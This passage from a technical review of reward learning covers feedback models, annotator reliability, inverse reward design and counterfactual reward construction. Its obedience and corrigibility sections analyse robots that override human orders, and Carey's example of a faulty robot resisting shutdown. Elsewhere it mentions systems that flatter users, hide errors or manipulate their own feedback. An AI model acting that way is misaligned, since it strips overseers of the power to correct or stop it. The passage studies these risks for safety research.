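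Some authors whom Steinhardt and Evans mention have suggested that people's choices after careful thought are a better guide to what they want than their quick ones. If so, the designer could partially check a feedback model by inferring a reward from quick answers and testing whether it predicts what the same people choose after taking advice or trying both options. This check relies on an assumption about reflection instead of an assigned reward. It would catch many slips and misunderstandings, but it might not catch Bob's addiction, since he may reflect at length and still expect to fail.

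### Outcomes that people can't judge

An experimenter who assigns the reward and controls the outcomes knows which outcome is better, and can measure how often people misjudge this. For example, they could pay participants for diamonds, show them photographs of diamonds and painted rocks, and count how often they mistake a painted rock for a diamond. That would test the part of the feedback model that describes what people believe, a part Lang and colleagues have to assume.

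The method works only where the experimenter knows the answer. Knox and colleagues designed their delivery task so that people could easily recognise bad driving, though finding the best route was hard. But nobody can mark participants' answers as right or wrong when the question is which of two city plans will leave people better off in twenty years. A designer can only measure people's errors on questions with known answers and assume that errors on harder questions follow the same pattern.

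That assumption could fail badly. People who judge real and painted stones correctly nine times in ten may be right less than half the time when they judge system output that looks good but isn't. The feedback model would then treat their answers as evidence for the wrong reward.

### Feedback under a system's influence

Held-out data only test a feedback model on the kinds of influence that the data contain. Suppose the designer tests the robot's model only with open questions, and half of the users are paid for each kind of stone. A model that treats every question as open would have a loss of just 0.325 on this test. But its average loss on leading questions would be 1.20, much worse than guessing at random, because users answer those questions with "rocks" nine times in ten, whichever stone they are paid for.

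People act differently when they have a helper, even an honest one. In Laidlaw and colleagues' data, an imitator trained only on people who built alone had a loss of 2.15 when tested on people who had an assistant, while one trained on people with an assistant had a loss of 2.06. The difference is small, but the assistant in those recordings was an experienced player who was trying to help. A system rewarded for approval may learn to flatter people or hide its errors, and recordings of people with a helpful partner contain little evidence of how people respond to such behavior.

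The designer can add leading questions, flattery and false reports to the test, but can only include forms of influence they have thought of. They can also assign goals to participants and have them talk to the actual system, which tests whatever forms of influence the system uses at the time. Further training may change the system's behavior, so the designer would have to repeat the test with each new version. Feedback from ordinary use can't replace these tests, because it shows what people said under the system's influence but not what they wanted.

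## Putting uncertainty over the feedback model

A designer who has tested several feedback models may still not know which of them fits the next user. Defenders of reward learning reply that the designer doesn't need to know. The designer can give the system a set of feedback models, with a probability for each, as long as the set contains one that is good enough. The system then uses the user's answers to update these probabilities along with those of the rewards.

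### Two feedback models at once

Let m stand for a feedback model. Bayes' rule now applies to pairs of a reward and a feedback model:

$$P(\Theta, m \mid D) \propto P(\Theta)\,P(m)\prod_i P(D_i \mid \Theta, S_i, A_i, m)$$

Summing the results over every m gives the probability of each reward. Multiplying P(Θ) by P(m) assumes that what a person wants is unrelated to how she chooses, and a designer who doubts this can use a joint prior instead.

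Suppose the robot asks its user to choose between a diamond and a rock. With probability 0.8 she is attentive, meaning she follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and picks the stone she wants with probability 0.881. With probability 0.2 she is inattentive and always picks whichever stone the robot shows first. The robot asks three times, showing the diamond first each time, and she always picks the diamond.

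If she is attentive and wants diamonds, the weight is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.881³ = 0.273. If she is attentive and wants rocks, it is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.119³ = 0.0007. If she always picks the first stone, the weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 whichever stone she wants. The four weights add up to 0.474, so the probability that she wants diamonds is (0.273 + 0.1)/0.474 = 0.79. A robot that considered only the attentive model would have reached 0.998.

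Repeating the same question makes the inference worse. An attentive person slips about one time in eight, so a long run of picks without a slip begins to look like inattention. After she has picked the diamond ten times, with the diamond always shown first, the probability that she wants diamonds has fallen to 0.68.

The robot learns much more if it shows the rock first in the fourth question:

| | Before any question | After three picks of the diamond, shown first | Rock shown first, she picks the diamond | Rock shown first, she picks the rock |
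|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, wants diamonds | 0.40 | 0.577 | 0.9997 | 0.140 |
| Attentive, wants rocks | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| Picks the first, wants diamonds | 0.10 | 0.211 | 0 | 0.429 |
| Picks the first, wants rocks | 0.10 | 0.211 | 0 | 0.429 |
| Wants diamonds, in total | 0.50 | 0.79 | over 0.999 | 0.57 |

If she picks the diamond, she doesn't always pick the first stone, and the robot can give her three earlier answers full weight again. If she picks the rock, she is probably inattentive, and the robot discounts nearly everything she has told it.

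Two feedback models with a probability for each are really one larger feedback model. Summing over m gives a single likelihood P(D | Θ, S, A), which the designer still had to write, and Everitt and colleagues' point that the agent can't learn the likelihood from data applies to it. But under either the attentive or the inattentive model alone, no answer affects how the robot should interpret another. When the robot considers both models, each answer affects how it should interpret the others, so it adjusts to the person even though the designer wrote only two crude models.

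*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) applies this idea to people who may hold false beliefs or give in to temptation. Its algorithm infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. Human volunteers who were shown the same choices also explained some of them as systematic mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans give an example of why an algorithm has to weigh such explanations against each other. If someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work, she may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about her preferences.

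*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tests this approach on language models playing three games in which a player's own payoff conflicts with other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. The method infers how much weight a player puts on each of these and how it makes decisions, including how far ahead it plans, whether it tends to repeat itself and how often it chooses at random. Inferring both together predicted held-out choices better than assuming optimal planning, and a model fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others.

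The researchers had also told the players which priorities to adopt, using 24 different profiles. The inferred priorities broadly matched the instructions, with exceptions that varied by priority, game and language model. These exceptions are hard to interpret because either the inference could have failed or the language model could have not followed its instructions.

### Learning from other people

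The probability of 0.2 for an inattentive user was the designer's guess. A hierarchical prior lets the robot learn this number from other users. Let λ be the share of people who always pick the first option. Each person j has her own intended reward Θ_j and feedback model m_j, and everyone shares λ:

$$P(\lambda, \Theta_{1:J}, m_{1:J} \mid D) \propto P(\lambda)\prod_{j=1}^{J} P(\Theta_j)\,P(m_j \mid \lambda)\prod_i P(D_{ji} \mid \Theta_j, S_{ji}, A_{ji}, m_j)$$

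Suppose the designer's prior for λ is equivalent to having met five people, one of whom was inattentive and always picked the first option. The robot then serves 95 users and asks each of them the same question many times in both orders, which is enough to identify the inattentive ones. If it finds 4, its estimate of λ is (1 + 4)/(5 + 95) = 0.05. When the next user picks the diamond three times, with the diamond always shown first, the robot assigns probability 0.93 to her wanting diamonds. If 44 of the 95 had been inattentive, the estimate would be 0.45 and the probability only 0.65.

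So pooling gives the robot a well-informed starting point for a new user. The robot also didn't need to know what any of the 95 users wanted. It only had to assume that the order of two stones doesn't affect how much anyone wants them, though few biases are this easy to separate from preferences.

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) describes this structure for demonstrations by one person doing many tasks or by many people doing the same one. In the first version, each demonstrator has her own β, drawn from a distribution that the system learns. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf find the Boltzmann formula awkward to justify, so their second version replaces it with a prior on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible result. For example, a designer might give a probability of 0.63 to a shortfall of at most 0.5. Rewards under which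 the demonstrator's shortfall would be much larger than 0.5 then become improbable. Specifying this prior is simpler for a designer than specifying a formula for every choice.

Pooling can't make up for knowing very little about each person. Steinhardt and Evans point out that companies usually have short records of many people and rarely have a long record of one. Suppose the robot asks each of thousands of users a single question, showing the stones in random order, and 60 per cent pick the first stone. Perhaps a fifth of the users always pick it, or perhaps every user is distracted a fifth of the time. Both explanations predict exactly 60 per cent, but if a user picks the diamond three times when the robot shows it first, the probability that she wants diamonds is 0.79 under the first explanation and 0.97 under the second. To find out which is right, the robot has to ask the same people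 more than once.

### What pooling has achieved

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured the benefit of pooling on ratings that people gave to language models' answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Some people give high scores to everything and others use only part of the scale. Raj converts a reward model's score into each person's rating with a straight line, and estimates the line by mixing her own data with everyone else's. The weight on her own data is

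$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

where τ² is how much people really differ and V_j is how uncertain her own estimate is. For illustration, suppose people's usual scores have a variance of 100 around an average of 50, and one person's ratings so far average 70. If she has given only a few, so that V = 300, her weight is 0.25 and the estimate of her usual score is 55. With more ratings, and V = 25, her weight is 0.8 and the estimate is 66.

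For 1,394 people, the typical error on held-out ratings was 25.5 points with one line for everybody, 23.7 with a separate line for each person and 23.3 with the mixture. Most of the improvement over the single line came from knowing whether somebody usually gives high or low scores, which reflects how a person uses the scale rather than what she likes. That part of the improvement appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information. The method also left the ranking of answers unchanged, because a rising straight line preserves their order, though the size of the scores can still matter when developers train on them. With some other reward models, the method made predictions worse.

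Pooling matters more when some people aren't trying. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) infer a reward for each item and a β for each worker from the same comparisons. A β of 1 means a good worker, 0 means one who answers at random, and −1 means one who gives the opposite of the right answer. They tested the method on 250,249 answers from 4,091 workers who were asked which of two photographed people was older, so they could check the results against real ages.

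With the original workers, the method ordered 79.2 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0 per cent for a model that treated all workers alike. There was probably little left to gain, since whoever collected the data had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. The researchers then added simulated bad workers, including some who always picked the same side, until these made up 44.4 per cent of the total. The models that ignored reliability got much worse, while the new method and two others that estimate a β for each worker held up best. However, these methods all did somewhat worse when there were few answers from which to estimate their many extra parameters.

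None of the models in this experiment describes a worker who always picks the left-hand photograph. When the sides are random, the system still rightly ignores such a worker's answers, because they look like those of a worker with β = 0. If one photograph had always been on the left, she would have looked like a reliable worker who thought the person in it was older.

### When the right model is missing

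The robot that considers attentive users and users who pick the first stone has learned to show the rock first, which corrected its mistake about a user who always picked the first stone. The same order misleads it when a user always picks the last stone. She picks the diamond every time, which rules out the robot's only inattentive model, so the robot concludes that she is attentive. After three answers it gives a probability of 0.998 to her wanting diamonds, and after ten it is almost certain, although her answers contain no information about what she wants.

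Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) state the general rule for independent observations in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* If the true hypothesis is in the set and has a positive prior probability, and every hypothesis in the set predicts something different, the posterior converges on the truth. If the true hypothesis is missing, the posterior converges on whichever hypotheses come closest to predicting the data. Here the closest hypothesis is an attentive user who wants diamonds. Under the robot's model, such a user would give each of the observed answers with probability 0.881, compared with 0.119 for an attentive user who wants rocks and zero for a user who picks the first stone.

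The closest hypothesis in a set can be far from the truth about what a person wants. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who keeps forgetting her passwords and resetting them. A system with no model of forgetting may infer that resetting passwords is her goal. Most hypothesis sets also leave out the possibility that a user is still finding out what she likes.

Varying the questions helps reveal when the correct feedback model is missing from the robot's set. If the robot had shuffled the stones, the user would have picked whichever came last every time. Both of the robot's models make that pattern very improbable, so it could have stopped trusting either of them. This works only if the robot varies the factor its models leave out, and a designer who never thought of order effects has little reason to shuffle.

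### When two explanations predict the same answers

A complete set doesn't guarantee an answer either. If two hypotheses give the same probability to everything the user does, Bayes' rule multiplies both by the same number, and their odds never change:

$$\frac{P(\Theta_1, m_1 \mid D)}{P(\Theta_2, m_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(\Theta_1, m_1)}{P(\Theta_2, m_2)}$$

In the table, the two rows for a user who picks the first stone are always equal, so the robot never learns what she wants.

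The contrarian, who nine times in ten names the opposite of what she wants, causes the same difficulty. Suppose the designer assigns a probability of 0.01 to the user being a contrarian and 0.99 to her being someone who names what she wants nine times in ten. If nine in ten of the user's answers are "diamonds", the probability that she wants diamonds soon reaches 0.99 and never goes higher. This is the practical consequence of the proof that behaviour alone doesn't determine reward.

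Learning from other people doesn't remove the problem. In Shejole and colleagues' model, as in any Boltzmann model, multiplying every reward by some number and dividing every β by it changes no prediction. That number could be −1, which would turn every good worker into a contrarian and reverse the ranking of faces by age. The comparisons can't rule this out, so something else has to, such as a prior under which most workers are honest.

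### The prior at the top

A hierarchical prior replaces the designer's guess about one person with a guess about people in general. Another level could replace that guess too, but the designer still has to write the top level by hand. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf describe theirs as one "which we select ourselves". The prior chosen for *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems understand emotions, assumes that annotators are probably fairly reliable but not perfect. It also keeps the reliability estimate for someone who has given only a few answers from becoming extreme.

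Critics could call this the same burden moved up another level. Whether it matters depends on how well data can correct the designer's mistakes. Suppose the designer had badly misjudged λ, expecting four people in five to pick the first stone. Data from 95 users, 4 of them inattentive, would correct most of this mistake. The estimate would be (4 + 4)/100 = 0.08 instead of 0.05, and the next user's three picks of the diamond would give a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.93.

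Data from a million people wouldn't correct a mistake about how common contrarians are if the whole population's answers could be read either way. Nor can any amount of data raise the probability of a model that the designer left out. So the regress is mostly harmless for numbers such as λ, but not where the prior has to specify which models are possible and which behaviour counts as a mistake. Those judgements are few and often short, but the designer makes them without help from the data, however many levels the prior has.

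### When it is right to disregard an order

A robot that infers what its user wants will sometimes disobey her. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that this can be good. A self-driving car, for example, should let its owner take over in the snow but not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

In their model, a person who knows the reward gives an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. They measure the benefit of letting the robot decide by

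$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})\big]$$

The analysis mostly covers tasks in which one step doesn't affect the next. If the robot's model is correct and it maximises expected reward, Δ is never negative. Such a robot obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes.

For example, suppose a user known to be attentive picks the diamond three times and then orders a rock. The odds that she wants diamonds drop from 403:1 to about 55:1, a probability of 0.98, so the robot does better to treat the order as a slip and bring a diamond. But this depends on knowing that she is attentive. The robot with two feedback models would assign a probability of only 0.57 if it had shown the diamond first three times and the rock first the fourth time. Bringing a diamond would then have an expected reward of 0.14, and asking another question would probably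 be better than bringing either stone.

Milli and colleagues also ask what happens when the robot's model is wrong. If a robot ignores its prior and picks the reward that makes the orders most probable, it acts the same whatever β it assumes, but the actions of a robot that uses its prior can depend on β. Suppose a robot of the second kind starts with a probability of 0.9 that the user wants rocks, and she says "diamonds" once. With β = 1 the probability of diamonds rises to 0.45 and the robot fetches a rock, while with β = 2 it rises to 0.86 and the robot fetches a diamond. Fixing β at the wrong value is therefore riskier for the ideal Bayesian robot, which uses its prior, and this is a reason to leave β uncertain.

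Leaving a relevant feature out of the candidate rewards is worse than including an irrelevant one. The user whose flower bed lies on the straight route to the goal area might order the robot to take the detour. If none of the robot's candidate rewards includes flowers, the straight route is better under all of them, and the robot never obeys. In simulations, robots that lacked relevant features obeyed too seldom and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than they needed to but still did better than robots that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

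Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys, say, the first ten orders, then checks how many it would have followed if each had been the first order it received. The test is for a robot that ignores its prior and picks the reward that makes the orders most probable. Such a robot should follow nearly every first order, because almost any order makes sense under some reward. If it would have refused many, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, the test improved the performance of robots with missing features and did not make the others do worse.

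### A robot that doesn't suspect its own error

The benefit of autonomy depends on a correct posterior. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a robot that learns from its user through cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) can ignore her when its programming contains an error.

In Carey's example, a parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, and a safe one is worth 1. With probability 0.1, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. This robot always prefers the risky action, whatever it learns about θ and whatever the human orders. In 5 per cent of cases, the error is present and θ = 1, so the risky action is worth −50. Even if the robot takes the best action in all other cases, the expected value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

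Ordering the faulty robot to shut down doesn't help, because it expects a reward of 54 from carrying on when θ = 1 and nothing from stopping. If the programmers build in a rule that the robot always obeys a shutdown order, the human can order the safe action and then shut the robot down if it goes ahead with the risky one. This earns 1 when the robot is sound and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal in a way that prevents anyone from shutting it down, it will do so, and the expected result is negative again. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises earlier results on resistance to shutdown to a broad class of decision problems.

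Uncertainty would have solved the problem in Carey's example if the designer had allowed for the possible error. A robot that gave some probability to each version of the reward would obey an order to take the safe action, because the order makes sense only under the correct version and so is strong evidence for it. Carey answers that the designer would have to include every error that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values isn't feasible. Real systems will use approximations, which can also contain errors.

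Milli and colleagues' test can also miss such errors. Carey imagines a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and stores both under the same name. The human always orders the good one. The robot predicts her orders perfectly, passes the test, and then performs the bad one forever. A diamond robot that confuses diamonds with glass beads would do the same.

Carey concludes that shutting down should depend on one small module that programmers can verify, rather than on the prior, the reward and the rest of the program all being correct. Carey's examples seem to justify this. The sound robots in them work well, so learning with uncertainty can be useful, but the examples show that a designer shouldn't rely on it as the only safeguard.

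### Acting on the worst plausible hypothesis

A robot that maximises expected reward brings a diamond when the probability of diamonds is 0.57. A more cautious robot would refuse any action that could be harmful under some plausible hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues work out when refusing such actions gives a guarantee.

They rank the hypotheses from most to least probable. A hypothesis counts as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis always remains plausible. In that case,

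$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true hypothesis}) \le \max_{i \,\in\, \text{plausible}} P(\text{harm} \mid i)$$

In the example with two feedback models, the smallest prior is 0.1. A guarantee with 95 per cent probability requires α to be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so we use 0.004. Harm here means that the robot delivers a stone the user doesn't want. After she picks the diamond three times when it is shown first, it is still plausible that she wants rocks and always picks the first stone, so the robot delivers nothing and asks again with the rock first. If she picks the diamond this time, only one hypothesis remains plausible and the robot delivers a diamond. If she picks the rock, it keeps waiting.

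Caution therefore helps when two explanations fit the data equally well, because the robot accounts for both instead of betting on one. It doesn't make up for a missing hypothesis. The rule still fails with the user who always picks the last stone, because the robot's hypotheses don't include the one that would have stopped it.

Caution can also reduce reward, as Bengio and colleagues found in a simulated game. An agent chooses repeatedly among ten options with unknown payoffs, and the game ends in an explosion if a payoff is too high. With a very small α, the agent rejected almost every action, so it rarely died but got little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected almost nothing and often died. At intermediate values, the rule performed much like averaging the risk over all hypotheses, and sometimes had both more deaths and less reward than averaging did. *AI Research Considerations for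 Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also warns that too much uncertainty about the reward can make a system underperform.

There are milder forms of caution. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) learns both the reward and how reliable annotators are in different contexts, then picks the answer with the highest pessimistic reward estimate. An answer with an estimated reward of 0.9 ± 0.5 would lose to one with 0.7 ± 0.1. Cohen's *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023) studies an idealised pessimistic agent that learns with a mentor's help. If the mentor would never cause some new event, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably avoid causing it too. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might also keep a cautious agent from refusing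 everything.

That could easily happen with a contrarian. If the user has a 0.01 probability of being a contrarian, the hypothesis that she is one and wants rocks has a prior of 0.005. The 95 per cent guarantee holds under this hypothesis only if α is below 0.00025. But the hypothesis predicts her answers as well as the ordinary explanation does, so its posterior stays at about 0.01 and it always remains plausible. The robot therefore never delivers a diamond, however often she asks for one. To make the robot useful, the designer has to accept a weaker guarantee or assume in advance that the user isn't a contrarian.

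## Designs that leave less to specify

A designer has to write every feedback model the robot considers, so some researchers have tried to change what the designer writes. Inverse reward design keeps the hand-written reward but treats it as evidence about the intended one. A counterfactual construction replaces the feedback model with a prediction of what the user would do in harmless circumstances. A third line of work keeps a simple feedback model and teaches people to give the feedback it predicts.

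### Reading a written reward as evidence

The designer who forgot the flower bed wrote a reward that worked in every garden they tested. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot shouldn't take such a reward literally anywhere else. They compare this to conversation. When someone says "some of the apples are red", a listener usually infers that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". The robot likewise considers what other rewards the designer could have written, and where the designer expected the reward to apply.

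Their likelihood is a Boltzmann model in which the designer is the person choosing. Let w* be the weights in the intended reward, w̃ the weights the designer wrote, and M̃ the training environment the designer had in mind. Let ξ be a run, and φ(ξ) a list of how much of each feature it contains. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

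To evaluate this, the robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward and scores that behaviour by the intended reward. The better the score, the more likely the designer was to write those weights. A high β means the designer is good at writing rewards.

In the garden example, the robot can take a 6-step route over two flowers or a 10-step detour. It might assign equal probability to a flattened flower being worth −0.5, 0 or +0.5 to the user. The designer tested the reward in gardens without flowers, where any weight for flowers would have produced the same behaviour, so each probability stays at one third.

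| Value of a flattened flower | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.06 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| +0.5 | 1.94 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Worst case | −0.06 | 0.90 |

A robot that is uncertain about the reward still takes the straight route through the flowers if it maximises the average over possible rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample possible rewards from its posterior and plan for the worst of them, which leads it to take the detour.

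Computing the posterior exactly is impractical, since the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. One approximation uses a random sample of those rewards. The other assumes that the designer demonstrated the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, then applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The parameter β sets how many such demonstrations are assumed.

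### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps where a robot had to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, but 5 per cent of each test map was lava, which the simulated designer had never considered. They measured how often the robot entered the lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each kind of terrain, including lava. In a second version, it had two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test maps, one sensor identified lava as grass and the other identified it as the target, so a robot that relied on the wrong sensor would head for the lava. The robot that used inverse reward design avoided lava much better than one that took the written reward literally. In the second version, it went to squares that both sensors identified as the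 target.

The harder versions had no feature for lava. The robot received 50 numbers for each square, and the designer intended a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the researchers fitted a reward directly to the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, inverse reward design still helped the robot avoid lava. Every method did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, so the robot planned on a map that showed nothing unusual. Giving the robot only a list of categories may therefore remove the evidence it needs to notice something new.

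The method also makes a robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava, and they suggest having it ask the designer about unfamiliar things. It would have to ask about each new kind of thing, so the designer would end up doing some of the work saved at the start later, by answering questions.

### A feedback model of the designer

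Inverse reward design still needs a feedback model, but the model describes the designer instead of the user. Besides the reward, someone has to specify β, the features, the range of possible intended rewards and the environments the designer had in mind.

The result depends heavily on which environment the robot thinks the designer tested the reward in. Suppose it wrongly believes that the designer used the garden with the flower bed, and could have either left flowers out of the reward or given each flattened flower a weight of −0.5. It then treats the omission as deliberate. If β = 5 and the robot takes the best route under whatever reward it is given, the probability it assigns to a flattened flower being worth −0.5 falls from one third to 0.005. If the robot draws ten possible rewards and plans for the worst, the chance that at least one of them protects the flowers falls from 98 per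 cent to 5 per cent.

Still, the best argument for the method is that recording the training environments is much easier than describing how a user thinks. The designer also doesn't have to decide in advance what lava or a flower is worth, as long as the robot can represent that it differs from what was in those environments.

Planning for the worst case also requires choosing a reference point that counts as zero under every possible reward, because only differences between rewards matter. If one action is the reference point, the robot will choose it over any alternative that isn't better under every reward in the sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points and got the best results with the average behaviour from training, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

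The weakest part is the assumption about how designers make mistakes. The formula allows for random errors but assumes that a written reward will produce good behaviour at least in training. No human designers took part in the lava experiment. In Booth and colleagues' study of hunger and thirst, one participant wrote a reward under which the best behaviour was to keep drinking. A robot using the approximation based on demonstrations would treat that reward as a demonstration of someone drinking all day, and would conclude that the designer probably wanted that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of errors is simple and propose studying systematic errors, which would require a more detailed model of the designer.

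### The reward that would have been learned

The counterfactual construction starts from any learning process, even one the agent can manipulate. Armstrong and colleagues introduce it with another version of the envelope example, in which the agent must pursue the reward the envelope would have contained if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write a note, but it can't learn from that note what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

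Let ρ be the original learning process and π a fixed default policy. The probability of reward R in environment μ is

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\,P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

The formula averages what the original process would learn from each history that the default policy could produce in μ. The agent's actual behaviour doesn't appear in the formula, so the reward depends only on the environment, as uninfluenceable learning requires.

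Armstrong and colleagues tried this on a small grid version of the child who asks a parent about careers. The father is one square west of the agent and the mother two squares east. Money one square north is worth 10 under the banker reward, and a stethoscope one square south is worth 1 under the doctor reward. Each step costs 0.1. The original process gives each reward a probability of one half until the agent asks a parent, and the first answer determines which reward is correct.

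Under the default policy, the agent walks east three times and reaches the mother, so the counterfactual agent pursues whatever she would say. Armstrong and colleagues treated her answer as correct and scored both agents by it. They trained each agent 1,000 times in each case with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of every action from experience. The best policies earn the following.

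| What the agent believes at the start | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Takes the money without asking: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once: 0.9 |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Asks the father: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
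| The parents agree, but on either career | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but it spends four extra steps asking her because its reward changes only if it hears the answer. In the second case, it avoids asking because either answer would replace its half-and-half reward with the doctor reward. By its own calculation it earns 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1), but the money is worth nothing under the correct reward.

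When all four combinations are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It expects 5.2, the average of 9.7 and 0.7. But the parents disagree half the time, and then the agent collects the wrong object and earns −0.3, so its true average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent walks further to ask the mother and earns 5.0, the average of 9.5 and 0.5. In the last case, it can ask the father instead, because his answer reveals what the mother would have said. It therefore doesn't have to follow the default policy to learn what that policy would have revealed.

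When the parents may disagree, the advantage depends on the mother being right. If the father's answer were correct, the standard agent would earn 5.2 and the agent that follows the mother only 2.25. The construction prevents an agent from believing whichever parent is more convenient, but the designer still has to choose the right one to follow.

### What takes the place of the likelihood

Everitt and colleagues say that the counterfactual design avoids the problem of specifying the likelihood. A direct learner can't learn its likelihood from data, but the counterfactual agent only has to predict the reward setting that results when the user responds to a robot, which is observable. In their grid world, the agent can watch the user change the two settings and learn when she does. If the default policy is to walk to the user and stay there, the agent predicts that she would have set the reward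 to favour diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

This depends on two causal conditions. The agent must be able to learn the mechanism that produces the reward setting, and that mechanism must work the same way in the actual world as in the imagined one. The second condition could fail if the user becomes more trusting after months with a helpful robot. The robot would then have observed how a trusting user responds, but would need to know how she would have responded if she hadn't spent those months with it.

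The designer has to supply the default policy and the rule ρ that turns feedback into a reward. For the rocks-and-diamonds robot, the default policy could be to ask the open question three times, and the rule could be to pursue whichever stone the user names more often. If she answers correctly nine times in ten, the robot picks the right stone with probability 0.972. A direct learner with the correct table could do no better with the same three answers, and this design doesn't require the designer to specify the 0.9.

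But if the default policy asks the leading question, she says "rocks" nine times in ten whatever she wants. The same rule then makes the robot fetch rocks almost every time, so it is right only half the time. A direct learner with the correct table would treat her answer as uninformative. The designer of the counterfactual robot hasn't written any probabilities, but the rule is still a short feedback model, because it assumes that the default policy asks a fair question and that the user's usual answer is what she wants. The second assumption would also make the robot misread a contrarian.

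A default policy that is too passive causes a different problem. If the career agent's default were to walk north without asking anyone, the original process would never settle on a reward. The counterfactual agent would then pursue the half-and-half reward and take the money, even if both parents would have said doctor. The designer needs a policy that has little influence on the user but still prompts her to express what she wants. Such a policy seems easy to find for a choice between two stones, but it is hard to say what harmless behaviour by a system that manages a company would lead its owners to reveal their goals.

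The construction also protects against the agent's influence but not the user's own mistakes. If she would have mistaken a painted rock for a diamond under the default policy, the robot will pursue painted rocks.

Everitt and colleagues point out another drawback: the agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the default policy. Suppose the robot flattens flowers, and the user then adds a penalty for doing so. If the robot had followed the default policy and stood beside her, the flowers would have survived and she might never have thought of them. The robot can therefore conclude that the penalty isn't part of its reward. A direct learner can also ignore a correction, but only if it considers the correction uninformative.

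One proposal for keeping the user in control is to have the agent plan with its current learning process and ignore how any later change to that process would alter its own future behaviour. The agent then has no reason to prevent such a change. If the counterfactual reward causes trouble, the user can replace the learning process with one that outputs the current reward setting, which she can edit directly. This would let the designer start with an imperfect default policy. After this replacement, however, the agent no longer prepares for corrections the user might make later.

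### Teaching people to answer as the model predicts

A designer can also try to change how people answer so that their answers fit the feedback model better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports five experiments of this kind. Four used Knox and colleagues' delivery-van game throughout, and the other taught people in that game before testing them in a new one. Everyone learned how many points each outcome was worth and then compared short clips. The researchers tried to make people compare clips either by partial return, the points within a clip, or by regret, how far the clip fell short of the best possible play.

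The first experiment showed people each clip's partial return or regret while they chose. This only tested whether their choices could be influenced, because a designer who could calculate those numbers would already know the reward.

In the second experiment, participants learned to calculate either partial return or regret, practised on twelve pairs of clips and got feedback on each. Those learning partial return heard it called the "score so far". Those learning regret heard about the "biggest possible final score", which ranks clips with the same starting point in the same order as regret does. In a third experiment, people got the same training but then moved to a new game with a spaceship, asteroids and different points.

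The fourth experiment changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Other participants saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage preferences based on partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage preferences based on regret.

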